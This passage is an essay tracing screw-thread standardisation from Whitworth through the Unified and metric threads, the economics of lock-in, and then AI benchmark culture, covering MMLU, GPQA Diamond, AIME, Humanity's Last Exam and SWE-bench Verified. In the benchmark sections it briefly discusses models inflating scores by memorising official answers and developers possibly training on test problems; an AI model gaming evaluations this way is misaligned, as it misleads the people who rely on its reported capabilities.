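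Britain dealt with the problem in a similar way. On 24 October 1907 the Engineering Standards Committee held a conference to ask the motor industry whether the finer series of 1905 would meet its needs. Commercial Motor's *The Conference on Screw Threads* describes the meeting and lists British Standard Fine among the threads already standardised. The Bureau of Standards gives the usual date of 1908 for the thread's introduction.

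British Standard Fine kept Whitworth's 55-degree angle and rounded ridges and changed only the pitch. For bolts up to one inch, the pitch in inches is 0.1 × D^(2/3), where D is the diameter, and the committee rounded the result to a convenient number of threads. For a half-inch bolt, the formula gives a pitch of 0.063 inch, or 16 threads per inch instead of Whitworth's 12. Because the finer thread is also shallower, the core of the bolt is 0.42 inch thick instead of 0.39, and its cross-section is about 14% larger. A car maker could therefore use a lighter bolt for the same load.

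The motor industry approved of the series for most purposes but asked for changes. Mr Lanchester, a car maker, thought the steps between the smallest bolt sizes were too large. His own firm changed from English to metric pitches at five-sixteenths of an inch, which is almost exactly 8 millimetres, and he suggested that the committee do the same. Others complained about sparking plugs, which commonly had a metric thread. Several firms were making a thread that looked the same but wasn't interchangeable with it.

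A Mr Orcutt made a more basic complaint about the quality of bolts from manufacturers' ordinary stock. One prominent engineering firm had found it so hard to buy reasonably accurate nuts and bolts that it was about to set up its own department to make them. A member of the committee said his firm had already been forced to do so. The official standard was two years old by then, but the bolt trade was plainly not working to it.

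By 1911 British Standard Fine was the official British thread for cars, in sizes from a quarter of an inch to one inch. The committee had dealt with a weakness of Whitworth's pitches without asking anyone to give up the old thread. But a workshop that handled both cars and older machinery now needed two sets of taps and dies.

### Two wars and three countries

The difference between British and American threads caused little trouble while each country mostly repaired its own machines. It became a problem in the First World War because the Allies were buying munitions from each other's factories. In July 1918 Congress created the National Screw Thread Commission, led by the director of the Bureau of Standards, with members from the Army, the Navy and the engineering societies. The Commission adopted Sellers's profile as the "National Form" and sent a delegation to London and Paris in the summer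 of 1919 to discuss an international thread.

The delegates met with goodwill but reached no agreement. At home, the Commission had decided to leave existing American threads mostly unchanged, since any radical change would "involve great economic loss". That judgment concerned American manufacturers' own series, but the objection to a foreign thread was surely stronger. Britain and the United States tried again in 1926 and dropped that project too.

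The Second World War brought the same problem back on a larger scale. At its peak, American industry was making 200 million fasteners a day. The National Bureau of Standards' *Unified Screw Thread Standards* records the speeches made when the dispute ended, and several describe the problems it had caused. Canada was in the worst position because it built much of its military equipment to British designs but bought parts from the United States. C. D. Howe, its trade minister, said that Canadian factories had had to redesign the equipment around American threads. James Morrow of the Canadian Standards Association said that the country had worked with two thread standards and two systems of gauges through both wars.

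Talks resumed in 1943. William Batt of the American War Production Board admitted that he had at first been very lukewarm about the idea because he thought his board had enough troubles. Delegates met in New York that year, in London in 1944 and in Ottawa in 1945, where they almost settled the matter. Then the war ended and everyone wanted to return to peacetime work. Representatives of the three countries did not sign an agreement until 18 November 1948, in Washington.

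The result was the Unified thread. It has Sellers's 60-degree angle, while the tops of a bolt's ridges may be flat, in the American manner, or rounded, in the British. There was a coarse series for general use and a fine one for cars and aircraft. The table gives the number of threads per inch in the coarse series beside those of the earlier systems:

| Diameter (inches) | Whitworth | Sellers | British Standard Fine | Unified coarse, 1948 |
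|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 20 | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| ½ | 12 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| ¾ | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 1½ | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Thread angle | 55° | 60° | 55° | 60° |

The Americans gave way on the half-inch bolt, at least on paper. But the National Bureau of Standards' *1950 Supplement to Screw-Thread Standards for Federal Services 1944* (1951) still listed American half-inch coarse studs with 13 threads per inch, and half-inch Unified coarse bolts have 13 today.

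The British had more to change everywhere else, as Howe said and Sir Ewart Smith, who spoke for British industry, agreed. Smith warned that a complete changeover would take a considerable time. Percy Good, the director of the British Standards Institution (BSI), successor to the committee of 1901, called the new angle "a very serious step". BSI worked by agreement of all the parties, and the months since July had been too short to get a proper decision from industry. So it asked its committees for mechanical and electrical engineering, aircraft, motor vehicles and other trades whether they would accept a provisional standard for a trial of up to a year. They agreed, but only for bolts of a quarter of an inch and larger, because the British Association's small screws were too difficult to deal with in the time.

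The three governments intended to introduce the new thread first through their own purchases, especially for the armed forces, and nobody proposed a law to enforce it. Donald Carpenter of the US Munitions Board promised that military buyers would use their influence on suppliers, and T. R. B. Sanders of Britain's Ministry of Supply expected the services to specify Unified threads in new equipment wherever practicable. Firms that wanted those orders would have to use the thread under their contracts, but other firms, such as lawnmower makers, could carry on as before.

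### The odd man out

Edward Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, expected the transition to take only a few years. In Britain, BSI published the basic dimensions of the thread in 1949. The standards that applied them to bolts, screws and nuts followed in 1951, and Commercial Motor's *Unified Screw Thread Adopted* reported that the agreement could now be put into effect.

Four years later, an opposition member of Parliament asked how many types of thread were in common use in Britain. The government answered that there were three, including the Unified thread, and that only two of them were used abroad (Hansard, 1955). The new thread had so far joined the old ones instead of replacing them. As in Holtzapffel's day, firms that adopted a new thread still needed the old tools for repairs.

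The move to metric threads, rather than competition from the American thread, ended Whitworth's thread as a recommended standard. On 23 November 1965 BSI urged British industry to use metric threads in future designs wherever possible. *Nut and Bolt Sizes* (1965), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, describes a meeting in Mayfair at which eighty people from industry, government and BSI approved the decision. Sir Anthony Bowlby, chairman of BSI's general council, said that Whitworth had been the first man in the world to standardise screw threads, but "Unfortunately he is now the odd man out." He said it would be suicidal to stay with threads, "excellent though they are", that no other country recognised.

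The policy was milder than the newspaper's claim that Whitworth's thread was "obsolete" and that all British nuts and bolts would have metric threads. In a written statement in Hansard (1965), Frank Cousins, the Minister of Technology, called the Whitworth, British Standard Fine and British Association threads "obsolescent". They would be replaced gradually, and manufacturers would have to go on supplying screws and tools for many years to service existing equipment. Some industries that had already changed to Unified threads might also need to keep them for a while. Cousins supported BSI's advice but saw no need to add general recommendations of his own, and he announced no legal requirement.

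His reasons were commercial. More than 80% of the world's population lived in countries that had adopted or were adopting the metric system, and British trade with them was growing faster than with the rest. Harold Walker, a Labour member, objected that industry had invested vast sums in the Unified system after an international body recommended it in 1949. Cousins replied that the later decision followed more than ten years of study and would, on balance, help Britain sell more in its usual markets. Firms that had promptly followed official advice might therefore have to pay for two changes.

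Whitworth's thread was still in use decades after the policy, and BSI revised the standard again in 2007. According to the summary of BSI (2007), the threads had not changed since 1956 and would "undoubtedly continue to be used for many years", especially on spare parts.

### Arthur's model and the first adopters

On one reading, Britain got stuck with an inferior thread because it chose early. Several economists have tried to explain how an early choice could have this effect, starting from increasing returns to adoption, which include network effects.

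In his 1989 paper, Brian Arthur gave an example with two technologies and a line of adopters who all have the same tastes. Each adopter's payoff depends on how many people have already chosen the same technology:

| Previous adopters of that technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 |

The first person would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A. This makes A slightly better for the next person, while B would still give 4 because nobody has chosen it. Everyone therefore chooses A. But after 40 adoptions A gives 14, whereas B would have given 16 if the same 40 people had chosen it. Each person made the best choice available, and the later ones are worse off than they could have been.

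When workshops prefer different threads, which thread wins can depend on chance. Suppose half of all workshops start with a payoff of 5 from thread A and 2 from thread B, and the other half start with the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a thread adds 1 to its payoff. If the workshops choose one at a time in random order, each will at first pick its favourite. But once A is four adopters ahead, even a workshop that prefers B will get 1 more from A, so every later workshop will choose A. Sooner or later, a run of workshops with the same preference will give one of the threads such a lead.

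Increasing returns were at work in British workshops, but luck is a poor explanation of why Whitworth's thread won there, given his averaging of existing threads and his tools. Arthur also assumes a single market, which one technology should eventually take all of. Two threads survived for eighty years because a Philadelphia railroad gained very little from using the same thread as workshops in Manchester. Britain and America were separate markets, each with its own winner, until wars and trade joined them.

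### When everyone would gain by moving

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked what happens when a better standard appears after an industry has already settled on one. If all the firms want to change, and each knows that the others do, they will change, because the first firm to move knows the rest will follow.

The outcome may be different if firms are unsure about each other. Suppose two firms would each gain 2 by moving together, but a firm that moved alone would lose 5. If a firm believes the other will follow with probability p, its expected gain from going first is 2p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. If each firm puts the chance at 60%, neither moves, although both would be better off if they did. Farrell and Saloner found that firms can solve this problem by talking to each other when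 they all favour the change, but that talking can make it worse when only some of them do.

Their model does not explain the long failure between 1919 and 1945 well. The British and the Americans met to talk at conference after conference, and according to Howe everyone had acknowledged the need for a common thread for thirty years. But each country would have preferred the other to do most of the changing, and unlike the British wire makers of the 1880s, they had no Board of Trade to impose a compromise.

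The model fits British firms after 1948 much better. A manufacturer considering Unified threads had to guess whether suppliers would stock the bolts and whether customers would have the spanners. There was also a danger, which the simple version of the model leaves out, that everyone else might eventually move to a third standard. BSI recommended such a move, to metric threads, in 1965. A firm that had kept its Whitworth equipment through the 1950s could go straight to metric, so it benefited from its caution.

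### QWERTY and its critics

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that early designers arranged the keys partly to stop the type bars from jamming, and that the layout long outlasted this problem. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's rival keyboard recovered the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work.

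David named three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of the system must match, as typists and keyboards do. The system must also have economies of scale or network effects, and its users must have made investments that are hard to reverse.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard, finding that the Navy experiments had poor controls and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. In Earle Strong's 1956 test for the US government, retrained Dvorak typists did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. If Dvorak's keyboard had little or no advantage, the survival of QWERTY wasn't a failure. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that an outcome counts as a market failure only if people knew of a better choice at the time, would have gained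 on balance by switching to it, and still didn't.

### Inferior, or only different?

Screw threads meet all three of David's conditions, which explain why a standard is hard to leave but don't show that it is worse than its rivals.

Whitworth's thread was not clearly worse engineering than Sellers's. It was harder to cut and check, which mattered a good deal in ordinary workshops in 1864 but less once factories had precise machinery. Its rounded grooves held up better under repeated loads, and at nearly every common size it had the same pitch as the American thread. The coarse pitch was a fault in steel bolts, but Sellers's bolts shared it, and by 1908 British Standard Fine offered a finer pitch that corrected it.

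Britain therefore gave up a good thread in 1965 that had too few foreign users. Bowlby praised the old threads in the same sentence in which he rejected them, and Cousins mentioned no mechanical defects. He cited the costs of unnecessary variety and lost exports, which had grown because Britain's customers used other threads. Improving Whitworth's design could not have reduced those costs.

The history is clearly path dependent. If Sellers had copied Whitworth's table, the two countries might have shared a thread from the 1860s, when agreeing on one would have been easy. In 1948 Charles Sawyer, the US Secretary of Commerce, called it a pity that they hadn't. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, though, this was only bad luck. Sellers was choosing for American mechanics, who needed an easier thread, and he could hardly have foreseen that Canada would be building British guns with American bolts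 eighty years later.

The failure to agree between the wars is harder to excuse, because by 1919 the people in charge knew from experience what incompatible threads would do in another war. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that retooling may have cost more than it was worth in peacetime, and that agreement came within a few years once the benefit was large enough. This argument has some merit, but Batt's account of 1945 counts against it. He estimated that the delegates had been within months of a settlement and stopped because the pressure ended. Nobody at the signing mentioned having recalculated the costs.

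The firms that would have had to retool also did not bear the full burden of keeping two threads. Much of it fell on Canadian factories and on the armies waiting for their equipment. British and American bolt makers could each reasonably decide that changing was not worth the money, without counting what the difference cost Canada.

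## General knowledge and reasoning tests in AI model announcements

No AI benchmark has spread as far among developers as Whitworth's thread did among British workshops. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined a year of model announcements from 11 developers. The most popular benchmark was AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest, which appeared in just under half of the announcements. But almost three-quarters gave a score on at least one of the five leading tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which include MMLU, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

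### Four exams and how to mark them

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, dates from 2020. Its multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects and resemble those in school, university and professional exams. A law question might describe a contract dispute in a few lines and ask which of four rulings is correct. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

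Guessing inflates scores on MMLU, which offers four options per question. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest will get about a quarter of those right, for a score of about 70%. MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024, offers ten options, so a model that could answer 60% of its questions would score about 64%.

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. A typical one might describe a series of reactions and ask which of four compounds they produce. Its creators wanted questions that experts could answer but outsiders could not easily look up. They intended the test for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Developers mostly use it instead to show that a new model is better than the last one.

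AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so guessing is nearly useless. The first problem of 2025 asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is above 9, it can only be 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. A script can check the answer without reading the working, so a model that reaches 70 by faulty reasoning still gets the mark.

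The two AIME papers set each year contain 30 problems in total, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, ran each problem ten times and averaged the results. This reduces the effect of luck on the score, but the score is still based on only 30 problems.

*Humanity's Last Exam* is the hardest of the four. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented it for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. The test has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. Scale AI gave an example from ecology: how many pairs of tendons does a small bone in a hummingbird's tail support?

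Because exact answers can take several forms, a second AI model compares each one with the official answer. The model under test must also state its confidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers' results page, reports that the first models tested got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80%, which means their stated confidence was far higher than their accuracy.

A score on this exam also depends on who ran it. Scale Labs uses all 2,500 questions, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 questions without images, and in August 2026 it switched its judge from one OpenAI model to another. Scale Labs expects the choice of judge to affect scores only slightly, which is probably true, but the difference in questions is a bigger problem. Whitworth's table had a similar weakness before the committee added limits.

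### The tests developers advertised in 2025

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four are Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements named 231 different benchmarks, but 27 of the models were announced without any. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers often report further tests, so their figures cover only the benchmarks that companies advertise.

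Baack and colleagues ranked each benchmark by √(D × R), where D is the number of developers that mentioned it and R is the number of releases in which they did. A simple count of mentions would favour the habits of companies that release many models. Under the formula, a benchmark that nine developers mention in 16 releases scores 12 and ranks above one that two developers mention in 50 releases, which scores 10.

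AIME 2025 came first by this measure, appearing in 46.8% of the releases that Baack and colleagues analysed. GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro followed. SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, was seventh and Humanity's Last Exam ninth. MMLU was tenth, at 24.5%, and the fifteenth benchmark appeared in 16.0% of releases. Elsewhere in the paper, Baack and colleagues call GPQA Diamond the most frequently highlighted benchmark, which doesn't match their own ranking, but the top two were close.

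Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 of those appeared in only one release.

This long tail matters less than it might seem, because a developer can report obscure exams alongside a common one. A buyer comparing two models needs only one test that both developers ran, but often there isn't one. If each announcement had an independent 46.8% chance of including AIME 2025, two announcements picked at random would both include it only 22% of the time. Judging by the figures, about 17 benchmarks were each used by more than half of the developers, so a buyer could usually find a test that two companies had both used, though not necessarily for the two models being compared.

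AIME's share is probably a little low because the study counted each year's papers separately. Students sat the 2025 papers in February, so developers of models released before then could report results only on older papers. AIME 2024 ranked fifth separately. Counted as one annual series, AIME might have passed half, which would be enough to call it a de facto standard for mathematics. If so, the field's nearest equivalent to Whitworth's thread is a contest that the Mathematical Association of America writes for teenagers, and the association has no say in how AI developers use it.

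The developers didn't agree on what the tests measured either. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that mentioned it did the same. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from coding to "cost-efficient intelligence".

Baack and colleagues also found that none of the 231 benchmarks measured bias or resistance to malicious instructions. Developers usually report such results in model cards instead. A court or regulator looking for common practice in these announcements would find many mathematics tests but almost nothing on harm.

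### Who writes the tests

Of the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry, 39.0% in academia and 0.4% in government. For benchmarks published in 2025, industry's share rose to 49.3% and academia's fell to 33.0%. Among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, industry's share was 64.5%. These are shares of authors, not benchmarks, so a few papers with hundreds of names could shift them a good deal.

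Developers had written or helped write 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had created. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of the whole collection.

Developers can have innocent reasons for using their own tests. A developer knows what its customers do with its models, and the older public tests may be too easy. But it can also choose what to test, and when to publish, after seeing how its model performs. Whitworth had a commercial interest in his thread too, since he sold the taps. His customers could check for themselves whether a bolt fitted, but a reader of an announcement has to take the developer's test largely on trust.

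Paying for someone else's benchmark can raise the same doubts. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research company Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its creation, but the two companies kept this quiet until OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly on its FrontierMath score. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. Branford and Kraft do not show that OpenAI broke this promise, but the arrangement left outsiders unable to judge the score properly when OpenAI announced o3.

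### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that the official answers to 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam in model announcements came after this review.

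Part of that 60% is due to timing, because the exam appeared in January and a little under half of the mentions would have come after the review even at a steady rate. But mentions became more frequent after the review, so the criticism plainly didn't deter developers. The disputed questions are also a small part of the exam, since chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of it. Even if the 29% applied to all three subjects, it would amount to roughly 5% of the total.

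By selecting for difficulty, the organisers may also have selected questions with wrong official answers. They offered a $500,000 prize pool, received more than 70,000 submissions, and sent human reviewers the roughly 13,000 that several leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong official answer passes this filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If a hypothetical 5% of the submissions had wrong answers and all of these passed, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, and the reviewers would have to catch them.

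Errors in a test's official answers don't necessarily change which model comes first. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a model that would score 60% with a correct answer key will get about 54%, and one that would score 80% will get about 72%. The order stays the same, but the gap narrows, and a model that answers every question correctly gets only 90%. A model that has memorised the official answers is the exception, since it gets credit for the wrong ones too.

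The organisers had tried to clean up the exam before FutureHouse's review. Until March 2025, they paid people to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, and removed those that a person could easily find on the web. The number of public questions fell from 2,700 to 2,500.

After the review, the organisers maintained an updated version, HLE-Rolling, with corrections from outside experts, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling as a way for researchers to move on once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the point at which its errors hide any further improvement. A separate version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions that the organisers cleaned and refined with help from research communities.

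HLE-Diamond also changed the mix of questions. Half now count as reasoning and half as knowledge, and Artificial Analysis reports a score for each half. Images appear in 27% of the questions, about twice the previous share. Artificial Analysis scores models on all 1,000 questions even if they can't read images, so those models lose marks for something that has little to do with reasoning or knowledge.

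The two organisations that wrote the exam had the authority to correct it, which nobody had over Whitworth's thread in his lifetime. But the corrected version was a new exam with a similar name, and Artificial Analysis warns that its scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

### What the scores are supposed to mean

A test with correct answers can still be invalid. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Maria Eriksson and colleagues, described a "trust crisis" in AI evaluation. According to Baack and colleagues' summary of the review, the causes include failures of construct validity and a lack of standardisation.

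Branford and Kraft explain that to establish a test's validity, its designer must choose one definition of what it measures for one purpose, write questions to fit that definition, and then check that the scores reflect it. The definition is necessary because a word such as "reasoning" means different things to an engineer who wants reliable software and a psychologist who compares machines with people. Most designers skip at least part of this process. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, more than half either had a contested definition of what they measured or had none.

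Baack and colleagues compared the papers behind the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and found that all five distinguish knowledge from reasoning without explaining the difference. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam try to ensure that a model has to reason by excluding questions whose answers are easy to look up. But a fact can be hard to find and still require no reasoning. A model could answer a question about a hummingbird's tendons by reasoning from general anatomy or by recalling an obscure paper, and it would get the same score either way.

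This is a reasonable objection to calling such a score a measure of reasoning. It is weaker against the more modest claim on the organisers' page, that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions but would not show an ability to do research on its own. That kind of qualification is easy to leave out of a model announcement.

Branford and Kraft argue more broadly that once a test becomes a de facto standard, developers train their models to do well on it. Data costs money to collect and clean, so they have little reason to pay for material that won't raise the score. If a test has few questions about West African law, for example, a model can get a top score while knowing very little about it. Buyers then see a high score for general knowledge and assume that it applies to their own country. The assumptions of the people who wrote the test can therefore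 shape products for everyone else, although nobody intended it.

One example is RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model produces offensive text. It relies on an outside scoring service called Perspective API, which is now due to close. Researchers adopted the service's idea of toxicity in many tests, despite known biases. Wide adoption thus left many researchers dependent on someone else's judgement and scoring tool.

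Translating an exam doesn't necessarily make it less focused on the United States. MMMLU, the main multilingual exam in the 2025 announcements, is a translation of MMLU, so even its Swahili version includes questions about American law.

The evidence for the first steps of this argument is good. Kraft and other colleagues had studied 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. The last step, that developers leave out other material because of the benchmarks, is plausible but rests largely on reasoning about incentives. Developers might leave it out anyway because it is scarce or fewer paying customers ask for it.

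The 2025 rankings also show that developers don't all accept the same tests. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones, while MMMLU ranked eighth and forty-fifth, respectively. AIME 2025, however, ranked third in both groups. Chinese companies evidently didn't object to an American contest, and a test's country of origin matters least in mathematics.

### Does saturation get rid of bad tests?

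Someone could object that none of this matters for long, because developers have to replace a test once it is saturated. On this view, a bad benchmark could not last the sixty years that Whitworth's thread was in use before it became official.

The turnover is certainly fast. Artificial Analysis combines a selection of benchmarks into a single index of model ability. By September 2026 it had dropped all five of the most popular benchmarks of 2025, and Humanity's Last Exam followed in October:

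| Benchmark | Popularity rank in 2025 | Left the index |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | January 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | January 2026 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | January 2026 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 | August 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | October 2026 |

AIME 2025 was in the index for about five months. GPQA Diamond lasted longer, but Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". The best models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out. The top score on Artificial Analysis' results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 55.5%, from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer versions. Artificial Analysis replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond before any model it tested had come close to full marks.

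Developers can be slow to stop using an old test. By January 2026, when Nature published the Humanity's Last Exam paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, and critics had found many wrong answers in its official key. Yet MMLU was the most popular benchmark of 2025 among fully open-source models, five years after its release. An old test is cheap to run and lets a developer compare a new model with earlier ones. Multi-homing, or using several benchmarks at once, also lets developers keep it alongside newer tests.

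The reply also depends on bad tests saturating at least as quickly as good ones. Saturation removes tests that are easy for models. Wrong answers, vague questions and obscure facts make a test harder, so they help keep it in use. Humanity's Last Exam outlasted GPQA Diamond in the index, though only by about a month, and some of its difficulty came from its errors.

Replacing a test can add to this tendency, because new tests often start from whatever current models get wrong. CritPt, a physics benchmark in the index, is one example. When its second version came out, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 of its 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt, and kept the other 40 for the index. This is a sensible way to separate the best models from one another, but it selects problems by those models' weaknesses, and a physicist choosing 40 problems to represent the subject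 might have chosen quite differently.

Finally, a saturated test is no longer useful for comparing models, but it can still set a pass mark. If a hospital's contract requires 80% on some exam, the rule still excludes weak models even when the leading ones all score 95%. A test could stay in contracts or regulations for years after developers stop advertising their scores on it, and without their interest, hardly anyone would have a reason to correct it.

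### What carries over to the next test

When a benchmark falls out of use, its successor may keep many of the same conventions. Sometimes the same people work on both. Dan Hendrycks, who was first author on MMLU in 2020, also helped organise Humanity's Last Exam.

The subject balance has shifted further towards science and mathematics, the direction the critics disliked. In MMLU, 33% of the questions are classed as science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 44% as humanities or social science. All of GPQA Diamond is natural science. In Humanity's Last Exam, 41% of the questions are mathematics and 9% are humanities or social science. The categories don't match exactly (MMLU puts most of its medicine under "other"), but the trend is clear enough. Marking probably explains some of it, since questions with a single correct answer suit mathematics better than literary interpretation.

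The format of the questions has changed more. MMLU and GPQA Diamond are entirely multiple choice, but Humanity's Last Exam mostly isn't. By November 2026 the Artificial Analysis index had nine tests, none of them a conventional multiple-choice exam. About 60% of its weight went to tests in which a model works through a job step by step, such as changing real software or preparing business documents from thousands of files. HLE-Diamond counted for 10%. So early benchmarks did not fix the form of all later ones.

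Control of the tests is no more public than before. Artificial Analysis itself wrote the tests that make up 30% of the index. It has also moved towards private questions, which made up 40% of the weight in September 2026. Keeping questions private is a good way to stop developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking the answers. FutureHouse could find the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public.

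AI judges have also stayed in use longer than the exams. Artificial Analysis uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge business documents, and all three companies also have models in the ranking. It mixes the three to reduce the risk that a judge will give higher scores to work from its own model family.

The most persistent habit may be counting how often a model is right on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

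Much of that drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. A business that uses a model for thousands of routine tasks needs to know this, and it is easy to overlook when the single-try score is near 100%. Kelly and colleagues work at Google, so the benchmark they presented with this criticism of the usual ones also came from a developer.

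## SWE-bench Verified: how a dominant coding test was adopted and challenged

A company choosing an AI model to write software in 2025 would probably have seen the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. Baack and colleagues ranked the test seventh among the benchmarks developers advertised that year. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and by February 2026 was asking everyone to stop using it.

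### One task, from bug report to score

Open-source programmers publish their code for anyone to use, and many discuss it on the website GitHub. Users report faults there, and programmers submit fixes, called patches, along with small programs, called tests, that check whether the fixes work. SWE-bench builds its problems from these records. It gives a model the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and the model has to write its own patch without access to the tests.

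One of the 500 tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A user reported that Django accepted usernames with a line break at the end. Since a line break is usually invisible, two different accounts could appear to have the same name. Django checked names against this pattern:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The square brackets permit letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks. The dollar sign marks the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break, so a name ending in a line break is accepted. Django used the pattern in two places, and the patch replaced the dollar sign in both with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

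A model has to find the right file, work out why the pattern fails and change it. The scoring program then runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass. Here, a test would presumably submit a name ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. The program also reruns tests that passed before, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else, such as the handling of ordinary names. The model gets the task's 0.2 percentage points only if every test passes.

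### Cutting 2,294 tasks down to 500

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Its website lists 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The benchmark's weak point was its hidden tests, which programmers had written to check one particular repair, not to grade other people's. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that the library ignored one of its options and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" To pass, a model had to add a warning that the option was obsolete, in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

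OpenAI had a safety reason to care about this, because a test that marks correct work wrong makes a model look less capable than it is. The company used SWE-bench to help judge how much a model could do without supervision, as part of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking dangerous abilities.

OpenAI therefore worked with the SWE-bench team and 93 Python developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. This rule was strict enough that if each checker wrongly objected to one sound task in ten, three independent checkers would throw out 27% of the sound tasks. The checkers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests, and many tasks had both problems. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and picked the final 500 from the remaining 540 or so.

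SWE-bench Verified included as many long tasks as possible, but there weren't many. The checkers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks, and more than an hour for only 45. A high score was therefore evidence that a model could make small repairs to well-known Python projects, which is only part of a programmer's job.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if it had removed impossible tasks and not only hard ones.

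### A number for the sales deck

The best score rose from 74.9% around August 2025 to 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed scores from Anthropic's own technical documentation of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for the related model Mythos 5.

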